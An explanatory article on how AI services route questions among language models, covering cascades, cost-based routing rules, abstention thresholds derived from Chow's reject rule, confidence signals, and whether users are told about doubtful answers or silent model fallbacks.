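# Choosing among AI models when none is likely to be right, and whether to tell the user

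## What a model selection system does, and what it can do when every model may fail

A model selection system is the software in an AI service that decides which of several language models will answer a question. The models differ in price and ability, and the usual aim is to keep the expensive ones for hard questions. Such systems are already in commercial use. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) examined six, from OpenRouter, Microsoft Azure, vLLM, Not Diamond, Nadir and Orca. They described the premise behind these systems as sending each query to the cheapest model that can answer it correctly. For some questions, however, none of the available models can give a correct answer.

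For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" They did this in May 2025, and none of the models searched the web. GPT-4o, through ChatGPT, gave the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave a different title, with Harvard and 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave a third, with MIT and 2007. All three titles and years were wrong (the dissertation dates from 2001). The excerpts in the paper contain no hedging.

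Suppose a service has only these three models, at three prices, and receives this question. Whichever model the system picks, the user is likely to get a wrong title, stated confidently. The models a system can choose from, with their prices, are its *model pool*. A question that every model in the pool gets wrong is an *impossible question*. Whether a question is impossible depends on the pool, and a model with web search could probably answer the dissertation question easily. The term is also a little imprecise, because a model can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

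*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) sorts its test questions into three groups: trivial questions, which every model solves; decisive questions, which only some models solve; and impossible questions, which no model solves. The choice of model affects whether the answer is right only on the decisive questions. On impossible questions it affects little except the cost, which is why they need separate treatment.

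A few questions would be unanswerable for any pool of models. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark for the limits of what language models know, includes questions with no correct answer on record, such as which artist created the mural "Northern Survey" for the Alderport civic hall in 2006. A model earns credit on these questions only by declining to answer.

### Several models, and two ways to choose among them

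Cost is still the main reason to keep more than one model and route questions among them. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared 12 commercial models in March 2023 and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost 150 times as much per input token (a word or part of one) as the small model GPT-J. It estimated that a small business with 15,000 customers, each asking three questions twice a week, would have spent about $21,000 a month to send all 360,000 monthly questions to GPT-4. Those prices are long out of date.

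Reliability and privacy are also reasons to use more than one model. Chen and colleagues point out that a service with a single provider stops working when that provider does. Privacy can matter more than price or reliability. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, describe companies for which sending every query to a remote model is unacceptable, even if the remote model is more capable.

The two common designs differ in when they choose a model. A *router* picks one model for a question before any model has answered it. A *cascade* tries models in order, usually cheapest first, and moves to the next one only if it rejects the current answer. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) survey both designs and note that production systems often combine them.

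Switchcraft, which Agarwal and colleagues built at Microsoft, is a router for AI agents, programs in which a language model calls outside tools. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy 150 shares at the market price. The right model looks up the price and then places the order. Writing "Sell" for "Buy", or 1,500 for 150, does real damage. Before the request goes to any of the eight models in the pool, a small classifier estimates the probability that each would make a correct tool call. The router then picks the cheapest model whose probability reaches a set level. It has 20 milliseconds to choose, which is too short to consult a language model.

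FrugalGPT is a cascade. In one task, it determines from a financial headline which way the price of gold is moving. GPT-J answers first, and a separate small model scores the answer from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.96, the cascade returns the answer. Otherwise it calls a second model, J1-L, and returns that answer if it scores above 0.37. If neither answer scores high enough, the cascade calls GPT-4 and returns its answer. This last step has no minimum score, so a poor answer from GPT-4 reaches the user in the same form as a good one.

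The router calls only one model, but has to choose it from the question alone. The cascade can check a model's answer before deciding whether to call another, but it may need several calls, which costs more and keeps the user waiting.

### Terms

*Confidence* is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that a given model's answer is right. A *threshold* is the confidence level at which the system changes its action, such as the 0.96 in the gold example. A model *qualifies* if its confidence reaches the threshold. The difficult case is when no model qualifies.

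*Calibration* is the match between confidence and results. If a system gives 0.8 confidence to a large batch of answers, about 80 percent of them should be right. Raw scores from different models are often miscalibrated in different ways, so 0.8 from one model may indicate a lower chance of being right than 0.7 from another. Switchcraft therefore corrects each model's score separately before comparing it with the threshold. But even perfectly calibrated scores can fail to separate a model's good answers from its bad ones, as when a model is right 60 percent of the time and reports 0.6 on every question.

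*Abstention* means that the system returns no answer to the question and says so. *Coverage* is the share of questions that it does answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the standard definitions. They pair a predictor f with a selection function g, where g(x) = 1 means "answer question x" and g(x) = 0 means "decline". Then

coverage = E[g(X)]

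risk = E[loss(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / coverage

where E is the average over the questions that the system will meet, Y is the true answer and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Risk is therefore the error rate among the questions answered. Take a system that receives 1,000 questions, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong. Its coverage is 0.8 and its risk is 40/800, or 5 percent. If the models would have got 120 of the other 200 wrong, answering everything would have raised the risk to 16 percent. It would also have produced 80 more right answers, which is the price of declining.

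*Deferral* means passing the question on, either to a stronger model or to a person. Unlike abstention, which leaves the user without an answer, deferral requires someone or something else to produce one, and they may be worse at it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma and can output PASS, which leaves the case to a doctor. The model is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even less reliable on those, the model should give its prediction despite being uncertain.

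A *fallback* is the model or action that a system uses when its first choice is unavailable, blocked or not good enough. A *silent fallback* is one that the service does not mention to the user. *ADAPT* (2026), a method for routing queries to specialised services, has a threshold for queries that seem to fit none of the specialists and adjusts it as the number of specialists changes.

These words can mislead when they describe only one component of a service. The router Switchcraft "abstains" by sending the query back to the agent without calling a model. The agent may then ask the user to clarify, or it may call the most expensive model anyway, in which case only the router has abstained.

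### What a system can do when no model qualifies

A service whose three models all show low confidence on the dissertation question has six basic actions open to it.

| Action | What the user receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use the cheapest model | Probably a wrong title, at the lowest price | The user may rely on it |
| Use the strongest model | Probably a different wrong title | A higher bill, with no gain if the question is impossible |
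| Answer with a warning | Probably a wrong title, marked as doubtful | The user has to do the checking |
| Ask a clarifying question | A request for more detail | An extra step, wasted if the question was already clear |
| Pass the question to a person | Probably the right title, after a wait | Staff time and delay |
| Abstain | A statement that the service has no reliable answer | The loss of any answer that would have been right |

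The best choice depends partly on why the models fail. The dissertation question is already clear, so asking the user to clarify it wouldn't help, but a person with a library catalogue could answer it in minutes. Another *Know2Guess* question asks where someone put the spare key for the Harbor room after the evening check. The benchmark accepts only abstention, but a real service could reasonably ask which building the user means or whether there is a log to consult. A person looking into the Alderport mural would spend time and find nothing, so abstaining at once is better for everyone.

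The right response to low confidence also depends on what an error would do. Abbas and colleagues imagine an assistant that is asked to rewrite a meeting note, state a supplier's current return policy, and carry out an action on a customer's account. A bad rewrite wastes a minute of the user's time. A mistaken account action may be hard to undo, and attaching a warning to it helps little. The same low confidence could justify giving the user a rewritten note marked as uncertain, but having a person check the account action.

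Abbas and colleagues also list steps that change what the pool can do and may remove the difficulty before the system has to settle for one of the six: retrieving documents, calling a tool such as a calculator, or checking a draft before release. For the return policy, searching the supplier's current documents is likely to help more than using a larger model trained on older versions. Retrieval can fail too, and an outdated or badly matched document may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

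### Three things a system can be silent about

Suppose the service sends the dissertation question to its cheapest model and shows the result as an ordinary answer. The user may not know that the answer is doubtful, that it came from a different model than expected, or why the system chose that model.

A service can disclose which model answered, that the answer may be wrong, or that it switched models, without disclosing the other two. A user who sees the label "Answered by Llama 4 Scout" knows which model answered, but not how reliable it is on this question. With only the line "This answer may be wrong", the user doesn't learn that the service switched models. A notice that a stronger model was unavailable explains the switch, but a user could easily assume the answer is as good as usual.

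People need the three facts for different purposes. Someone about to cite the dissertation needs to know that the title is doubtful, and the model's name matters much less. A developer who has tested a product against one model needs to know when another replaces it, even if both are equally accurate, because the new one may format its output or handle odd cases differently. Knowing the reason helps people decide what to do next. It makes sense to wait if the cause is an outage and to rephrase if a safety filter blocked the request. If the service was saving money, the user may want to pay for a better model or go elsewhere.

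There are two reasons a service might not tell users that an answer is doubtful, and each calls for a different remedy. A router may compute a confidence of 0.2 for its best model and then discard the number, which the service could show instead. A cascade like FrugalGPT's doesn't require a score for its last model, so it may have no estimate to show until someone adds one.

Even without a router, users may not be told that the model has changed. Abbas and colleagues list several reasons a fluent answer can be wrong, including a model update that silently changes behaviour someone had already validated. The model name shown on the screen may stay the same.

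### Where the ideas come from

The option to decline is much older than language models. Chow studied it in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), while working at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read printed characters, some of them damaged by poor printing or by noise in the device. Chow looked for the lowest error rate possible at a given rejection rate. A second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described a general relation between the two rates and the best rule for rejecting characters, which weighs the harm of an error against that of a rejection.

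Many researchers then added a reject option to various learning methods. El-Yaniv and Wiener complained in 2010 that this work had left the limits of the trade-off between risk and coverage largely unexamined, and set out to find them. The field is now called selective prediction. Earlier methods gave every rejection the same fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues' method, learning to defer, replaces that penalty with the loss incurred by whoever decides after the model declines. The two approaches coincide when that loss is the same on every case.

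Cascades had a separate history. They already existed for tasks with a fixed set of possible labels, and FrugalGPT extended the idea to commercial language models in 2023. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) treats FrugalGPT as the first of its kind. FrugalGPT aims for the best average performance within a budget and has no option to return no answer. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, describe selective prediction and language model cascades as "two distinct strands" of research and join them by letting any model in a cascade decline to answer. The strands were never completely separate, since Madras and colleagues had already cited a cascading model among the work on the PASS option.

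Still, the two traditions use confidence scores for opposite purposes. When confidence is low, a selective predictor withholds the answer, while a cascade built to save money pays for another model's answer. If confidence is low for every model on the dissertation question, the selective predictor returns nothing, but a cascade like FrugalGPT pays for all three models and shows the user the last model's title, which is also wrong.

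## Why cost rules send hopeless questions to the cheapest model, and how pricing errors changes that

Many routers that aim to save money choose by some version of one rule. For each model i in the pool, the router predicts the chance p_i that the model will answer correctly and the price c_i of its answer. It then picks the model with the largest

p_i − λ·c_i

where λ (lambda) is the amount of accuracy that an extra dollar has to buy. Wang and colleagues point out that if the predictions are accurate, no other rule gets more expected accuracy out of the same expected budget. IRT-Router, one of the systems that Moslem and Kelleher survey, works this way: it combines each model's predicted performance with its cost into one score, and the highest score gets the question.

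For example, three models might charge $0.001, $0.01 and $0.10 per answer and have chances of 0.05, 0.055 and 0.08 of answering a question correctly. If a right answer is worth $1, λ is 1 and the models score $0.049, $0.045 and −$0.020. The rule therefore picks the cheapest model, whose answer has a 95 percent chance of being wrong.

Suppose instead that the question is easy, and each model's chance of being right is 0.87 higher, at 0.92, 0.925 and 0.95. Every score also rises by 0.87, so the cheapest model still has the highest score. Only the differences between the models' chances affect the choice, so the rule can't distinguish a question that every model will probably get right from one that every model will probably get wrong.

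*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* derives the rule from the slightly different goal of spending as little as possible while keeping average quality above a set minimum. For two models, this reduces to a threshold, λ, on the quality gained per extra dollar. In the example, moving from the cheapest model to the most expensive raises accuracy by 0.03 and costs $0.099 more. That is a gain of about 0.30 per dollar, below the required λ of 1. The paper warns that the fixed difficulty threshold some routers use only approximates this calculation. The two can give opposite results on hopeless questions, because a router that sends everything above a certain difficulty to the expensive model will send these there too.

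Leaving out the cost term changes which model answers, but some model still answers. *ICL-Router* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a router that always selects whichever of eight open-source models has the highest predicted chance of being right, however low that is. In the example, it would pick the third model, at 0.08. The router does well when some model can succeed. On the kinds of task it had trained on, it beat the best single model in its pool by 7.2 percentage points. But it profiles each model on 500 questions that only a few models can answer, which leaves out questions that none of them can answer.

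### Why a better model helps least on the hardest questions

The three chances in the example are close together, and the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, predicts this for very hard questions. It gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d, and puts the chance of a right answer at σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues fitted it to the results of 26 models and found that it matched their pass rates closely. Suppose a router *escalates* a question, sending it to a model of ability θ1 instead of a weaker one of ability θ2. The gain in accuracy is

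gain(d) = σ(θ1 − d) − σ(θ2 − d)

The gain peaks where its two terms have equal slopes. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), which is the same at x and −x, so the peak is where θ1 − d = −(θ2 − d). This gives d = (θ1 + θ2)/2, halfway between the two abilities. For very hard questions, σ(θ − d) is close to e^(θ − d), so the gain is roughly (e^θ1 − e^θ2)·e^(−d), which shrinks towards zero as d grows. The gain also approaches zero for very easy questions, because both models' chances of being right approach 1.

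With abilities of 2 and 0, for example, the models' chances of being right at d = 1 are 0.73 and 0.27, a gain of 0.46 from using the stronger one. At d = 4 the chances are 0.119 and 0.018, a gain of 0.10, and at d = 6 the gain is below 0.02. If escalating costs an extra $0.10 and a right answer is worth $1, the rule escalates only when d is between about −2 and 4. Easier and harder questions both go to the cheap model. The stronger model's relative lead grows with difficulty, and at d = 6 it is about seven times as likely to be right, but its chance is still only about 0.02.

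Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real results. They let a router escalate only 20 percent of their test questions and varied which ones. Escalating the questions between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave accuracy 6.3 points higher (±3.0) than escalating the hardest 20 percent. The advantage was also significant in every other dataset they checked except RouterBench.

Cost makes this worse because harder questions tend to get longer answers and services charge by the token, so escalating often costs the most on questions where it helps least. When the researchers escalated the fifth of questions with the shortest expected answers, accuracy came within 1.6 points of the result of escalating the hardest fifth, at 1.5 percent of the price. In what they call "accuracy hacking," the router uses the better model when that is cheap, whether or not the question needs it.

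### Six commercial routers against a coin toss

Wang and colleagues tested commercial routers by sending 800 questions to the six services in late August 2026, using 14 settings in all. The questions came from 17 benchmarks in eight categories, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. For each question, they recorded which model the router picked, ran that model themselves and graded the answer, so that the same prices and grading applied to every service.

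The baseline is a deliberately crude random router, which picks either Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with probabilities set so that its average cost equals the commercial router's. None of the 14 commercial router settings beat it. The table gives each service's best result.

| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Gap to the coin toss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
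| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
| Nadir (two tiers) | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 |
| OpenRouter (auto-beta, xhigh) | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 |
| Azure (quality) | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 |
| Not Diamond (quality) | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 |
| Orca (adaptive) | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 |

Only vLLM's router came within the margin of error, and the researchers had fitted it on their own training data. The coin toss did well in large part because of its pair of models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 at 4 percent of the cost, so almost any mixture of the two does well. Orca, by contrast, spread its questions over 96 models. Some routers also had no access to Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the researchers compared each router with a pair it could have used, five settings came within the margin of error and the others still did worse.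 They conclude that the shortfall is more likely due to a poor choice of models than to poor routing among them.

The researchers also measured the correlation between each question's difficulty and the ability of the model the router chose. On a scale from −1 to 1, it did not exceed 0.20 in any setting. So the routers took little account of difficulty, and a question that no model could answer was at most slightly more likely than an easy one to reach a strong model.

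This doesn't prove that the cost rule is to blame, because OpenRouter picks the models that its users call most often for similar tasks, and vLLM's router, as tested, optimized only for accuracy. Wang and colleagues claim only that buyers and benchmarks probably rate routers on cost and accuracy, which gives developers little reason to predict difficulty. The test was also limited to English benchmark questions and single requests, not conversations, and it ran each model only once per question.

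### Should the strongest model try anyway?

Under the standard rule, a hopeless question should go to the cheapest model, because every model will probably fail and paying for a better one is unlikely to help. Wang and colleagues disagree. They think users would rather have the more capable model try, and would ask it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered.

They therefore propose scoring routers differently on a "hard band" of questions that at least half the models fail, which make up 26.2 percent of their test set. A router earns credit for escalating these questions, whatever the accuracy or cost, and must be both accurate and cheap on the rest. They describe this as a design choice and make it optional for readers who disagree.

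Massa and Cristofanilli (2026) take the opposite view in *Brick*, a technical report on a router of the same name. They contrast a request for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, which all three of their models can write, with a request for a proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which none can produce. They count the frontier model's fee for attempting the proof, and the minutes spent waiting for it, as waste.

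Wang and colleagues' own figures partly support the second view. On the hard band, Opus 5 led Gemini 3.7 Flash by 7.2 points, with a margin of error of 7.6 points. They also simulated a router that was given the true difficulty of every question and sent the hardest ones to Opus 5 and the rest to gpt-oss-20b, a much weaker model. At $40 per 1,000 questions, this router was 6.4 points less accurate than the coin toss, because it spent its budget on long answers to questions that Opus 5 often got wrong too.

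However, a second run might succeed where the first failed, and even a failed attempt can have some value. A strong model may get a proof half right, or write code that needs one correction, but accuracy scores count both as zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that partial credit could make the difference measurable, but they find it difficult to assign. In the three-model example, the most expensive model scores $0.069 below the cheapest, so to justify choosing it, the user would have to value its attempt at about seven cents more. That seems plausible for a proof but not for the title of a dissertation, because a wrong title is equally useless from any model.

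### How common these questions are

The Brick report ran all three open models in its pool on every question in its test set. The 5,504 questions cover coding, mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions, creative writing and planning.

| Model | Average cost per call | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | $0.0014 | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.0029 | 73.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.0307 | 75.0% |
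| At least one of the three | – | 83.3% |

No model solved the remaining 922 questions, or 16.75 percent. At the average prices, sending them all to Kimi would cost about $28, compared with $1.28 for Qwen, and neither model would get any right.

Massa and Cristofanilli count a question as unsolved if the model gives a wrong answer, refuses, breaks a formatting instruction or writes code that fails its tests, so the 922 unsolved questions are not all confident errors. Kimi failed 1,375 questions, but at least one of the two cheaper models solved 453 of those, leaving 922.

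The report scores every router as wrong on all 922 questions, since a router is right only if the model it picks solves the question. A router that declined them all would score the same as one that answered them all wrongly, so anyone who tunes a router on such a benchmark has no reason to let it decline.

### What deployed routers do by default

Developers who install a router have to decide what happens to requests that match none of its routes. According to their documentation, three deployed products send these requests to a model chosen in advance.

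In Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for calling models, the operator picks two models from one family, names one as the fallback, and sets a required difference in response quality. According to AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock*, the router predicts how good each model's response will be and uses the fallback unless the other model is better by that margin. The AWS News Blog post that introduced the feature, with a router for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, similarly describes the fallback as the model used when no chosen model meets the requirement.

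This is the cost rule's weakness in another form, because the test again depends on a difference. On a hopeless question both predictions are low and close together, so the fallback answers. Whether that means the weaker model or the stronger one depends on which the operator named. Bedrock does at least identify the model in its response. (Wang and colleagues left Bedrock out of their comparison because it offered only outdated models.)

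*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software of the same name that chooses a model for each request using signals and rules. The signals include keywords, the subject of the request and its apparent complexity. An operator combines them into "decisions", such as sending mathematical requests to a certain model. If no decision matches, the request goes to a default model, as vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025) explains. The sample file in vLLM Semantic Router's *Configuration* labels the setting for this model "Fallback model". A hopeless mathematics question still matches the mathematics decision, so it goes to the mathematics model, not the default. The software can also check responses for hallucinations if the operator turns that option on.

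LiteLLM, a gateway that developers use to call models from many providers, has two routers. One of them, *Semantic Auto Router (deprecated)*, compares a request with example phrases for each route. If no similarity score reaches its threshold, the default model answers. In the sample configuration, the default is GPT-6 Luna, and the two routes lead to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

The newer router, described in LiteLLM's *[Beta] Auto Routing*, sorts requests into four tiers from "simple" to "reasoning". Its standard method looks for features such as length, code, technical terms and phrases like "step by step". The question about Adam Kalai's dissertation is short and has none of these signs of difficulty, so it would probably land in the simple tier and go to the model the operator chose for the easiest requests. An operator can have a language model or another classifier choose the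 tier instead. If that classifier fails, the request goes to the standard method or to the default model. For one kind of classifier, the log includes a confidence figure, but LiteLLM cautions that the figure applies to the choice of tier, not to the correctness of an answer.

LiteLLM also reports the router's savings by comparing the cost of each request with what it would have cost on the most expensive model in the top tier. The formula doesn't include accuracy, so a wrong answer from the cheapest model counts as the same saving as a right one of the same length.

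All three products use the default when the router can't classify the request or finds too little difference between models. A low chance of a right answer doesn't trigger the default in any of them.

### Putting a price on errors and on abstaining

The standard rule gives a wrong answer a value of zero, minus the model's fee. Two more prices repair this. Let V be the value of a right answer, W the cost of a wrong one and A the cost of abstaining, which covers the user's disappointment and the trouble of looking elsewhere. Then

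value of answering with model i = p_i·V − (1 − p_i)·W − c_i

value of abstaining = −A

Answering with model i is at least as good as abstaining when the first line is no smaller than the second. Solving for p_i gives

p_i ≥ (W + c_i − A) / (V + W)

This is Chow's rule for rejecting characters, with the model's fee added. Each model has its own threshold, which is slightly higher for expensive models. If no model reaches its threshold, the system abstains. If several do, it should use the one that exceeds its threshold by the most, because that margin multiplied by V + W equals how much better answering is than abstaining.

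Return to the three models, with a right answer still worth $1. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $2 and abstaining costs $0.10.

| Option | Chance of being right | Value if errors cost nothing | Value if an error costs $2 | Chance needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest ($0.001) | 0.05 | $0.049 | −$1.851 | 0.634 |
| Middle ($0.01) | 0.055 | $0.045 | −$1.845 | 0.637 |
| Most expensive ($0.10) | 0.08 | −$0.020 | −$1.860 | 0.667 |
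| Abstain | – | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | – |

Abstaining now beats the next-best option by about $1.75, and no model is close to its threshold. On the easy question, the models' chances of being right were 0.92, 0.925 and 0.95, so all three meet their thresholds and the system answers.

The two prices only work together. If the service can abstain but errors cost nothing, the cheapest model still wins, with a value of $0.049 against −$0.10 for abstaining. If errors cost something but the service has to answer, accuracy just becomes more valuable, as if λ had fallen from 1/V to 1/(V + W). The hopeless question can then go to a more expensive model. The middle model wins once an error costs more than $0.80, and the most expensive one wins above $2.60. A designer who penalises errors but doesn't let the system decline will pay more for answers that are almost as likely to be wrong.

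Published versions of Chow's rule assign different values to right answers, errors and abstentions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the usual version for classifiers, in which the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for an error and c(x) for a rejection, which can vary with the question x. The system rejects when its best class has a probability of 1 − c(x) or less. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies the rule to an agent that turns clinical questions into database queries. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points (a different λ from the one in the cost rule). Withholding an answer to an answerable question earns 0, so the agent should deliver its answer only if p ≥ λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds, the same as for the most expensive model above, whose $0.10 fee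 happens to cancel the $0.10 cost of abstaining.

That benchmark also awards a full point for abstaining when the question has no answer, which makes A negative in those cases. A service could reasonably do the same if its users value learning that the information doesn't exist.

### Who sets the prices, and what happens when they are wrong

In the products described above, the operator makes these choices, usually without stating a price. Bedrock lets the operator set a difference in quality, and Brick provides a single dial between maximum quality and maximum saving. Neither setting includes the cost of a wrong answer, which falls mostly on the user. The operator pays the model's fee, which is easy to put into a formula because it appears on every bill. The operator's own interests may also favour a low figure for W.

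A single price for the whole service is also too coarse. The badly rewritten meeting note and the mistaken account action from the previous section can't have the same W, and the c(x) in the general form of Chow's rule allows for this variation. In practice, a service might set three or four prices by type of request, but it would need a component that can recognise the types.

The next table shows how the threshold for the cheapest model moves as the two prices change, with a right answer fixed at $1. (Only the ratios matter, so doubling every price, including the models' fees, changes nothing.)

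| Cost of a wrong answer | Abstaining is free | Abstaining costs $0.10 | Abstaining costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| $1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| $2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| $5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| $10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

For the hopeless question, the prices can be far off without changing the decision. If abstaining costs $0.10, it is the best choice whenever an error costs more than about $0.16, so the $2 estimate could be more than ten times too high. If an error costs $2, abstaining would have to cost about $1.85 before it made sense to answer.

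The prices matter for questions with a middling chance of a correct answer. Suppose only the cheapest model has a real chance on some question, with a 0.70 probability of being right. A designer who sets the cost of an error at $2 will let it answer. If the true cost is $5, the answer is worth −$0.80 on average, which is $0.70 worse than abstaining. If the designer instead assumes $5 and the true cost is $2, the system abstains when answering would have been worth about $0.10, a loss of $0.20. In this example, setting the error price too low loses more money, and the loss grows with the true cost of an error. The harm from setting it too high is easier to overlook, because the service declines many questions that it would have answered correctly.

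Sometimes nobody can say what an error costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that limit the share of cases a system may reject, and proposes a separate limit for each of its classifier's two classes. A manager may well find it easier to approve a 5 percent limit on refusals than to put a cost on errors. But a fixed limit doesn't adjust to the number of hopeless questions. On Brick's test set, a 5 percent limit would allow 275 refusals and force the system to answer at least 647 of the 922 questions that no model solved.

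Even with the right prices, the rule needs good estimates of p_i. The same 2018 paper objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to get in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) partly answers this objection by showing that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability lies. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Similarly, a system could estimate the 0.05 in the example as 0.40 and still abstain, but it would make the wrong decision if it estimated 0.70, as it might for answers stated as confidently as the three dissertation titles.

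## Getting a confidence estimate that can be acted on

Language models don't directly output p_i, the chance that model i's answer is right, so a system has to estimate it from something it can measure. The possible measurements differ in how much compute they take, whether they need access to the model's weights, and how early they become available.

### Signals from a single answer

The confidence signal that needs the least extra computation is the probability that the model already gives every possible next token at each step. On a multiple-choice question, the system can read the probability of the letter the model picked. For longer answers, it can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) uses this average as a baseline. Both methods require the model's supplier to expose the probabilities.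 But token probabilities reflect wording as well as content. A correct date may score low because there are several ways to write it, and an invented dissertation title can score high because its words are very predictable.

The system can avoid the wording problem by showing the model the question and its answer, asking whether the answer is right, and reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This takes one more short call to the model.

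The system can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number next to its answer. This works through any interface and adds only a few tokens. However, the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer, and Chuang and colleagues warn that results can vary with the dataset and the prompt.

Their own method, Self-REF, trains the model to produce a better signal. First, the untrained model answers a set of questions with known answers, and the researchers append a "confident" token to each right answer and an "unconfident" token to each wrong one. They then fine-tune the model on these examples, blocking the part of the update that would teach it the wrong answers themselves. Afterwards, the model produces one of the two tokens after each answer, and the system computes

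confidence = P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident))

In tests with two small models on four question sets, this signal worked better than token probabilities, the yes/no check and stated confidence for deciding which questions to pass to a larger model. It also worked best for rejecting questions whose right option the researchers had removed, although they hadn't trained it for that. The method needs the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

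### Agreement among repeated samples

A system can ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers match. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) uses a simple version as a baseline, which takes ten samples and abstains if no answer gets a majority. This costs about ten times as much as one answer.

Kalai and colleagues give one example where checking whether repeated answers agree would catch an error and another where it could miss one. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least half of the trials gave the same wrong number.

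Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text, where two samples rarely match word for word. Zhang, Mehradfar and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing*, describe the steps. The system samples several answers, and a small classifier puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The usual entropy formula then measures how widely the answers are spread:

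entropy = −Σ p(C) · ln p(C)

where p(C) is the probability of group C. If p(C) is simply the group's share of the samples, ten matching answers give 0, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33, a five-to-five split gives 0.69 and ten different answers give 2.30.

Zhang and colleagues' own formula instead averages −ln p(C) over the groups without weighting them, so the nine-to-one split scores 1.20 and looks more uncertain than the even split, which scores 0.69. The version a software library uses is therefore worth checking.

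They used the scores to train a router between GPT-4 and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, their best version needed to send 56 percent of questions to GPT-4 to achieve a given improvement over Mixtral, compared with 79 percent for random routing. On mathematics and general knowledge, the reduction was only about 5 percentage points. The training labels record which model is less uncertain, or a tie if the two are close, so a question on which both models' answers vary widely can get the same label as one on which both are consistent.

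### Signals from inside and outside the model

An operator with access to the weights can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a question. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations of five reasoning models to distinguish solvable mathematics problems from unsolvable ones, such as those missing key information. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were more than 80 percent accurate, even though the models often went on to answer the unsolvable problems.

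Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, get a signal before the model writes anything. They take the model's raw score for the most likely first word of an answer and subtract its score for the most likely first word of a phrase such as "I don't know". In ten open models, the sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6 percent of the time. A small classifier that took input from the parts of the network that produce the margin was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at choosing correctly between answering and abstaining.

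Both methods learn to detect questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information. The question about Kalai's dissertation is different because it has an answer that the models get wrong. Another paper called *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) points out that even different kinds of unanswerable question need not share one internal signal.

Checks outside the model give the most direct evidence of whether an answer is right. A system can run code against tests or redo a calculation with a calculator. If a program fails a sound test, it is wrong. Passing is weaker evidence because tests cover only some cases. Somebody also has to write the tests. When no program can test an answer, a second model can check it, as FrugalGPT's small scoring model does.

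| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost per question | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A supplier that exposes them | None | With the answer |
| Yes/no check | The same, for a second reply | One short call | After the answer |
| Stated confidence | Any interface | A few tokens | With the answer |
| Confidence token | Weights and labelled training questions | Almost none after training | With the answer |
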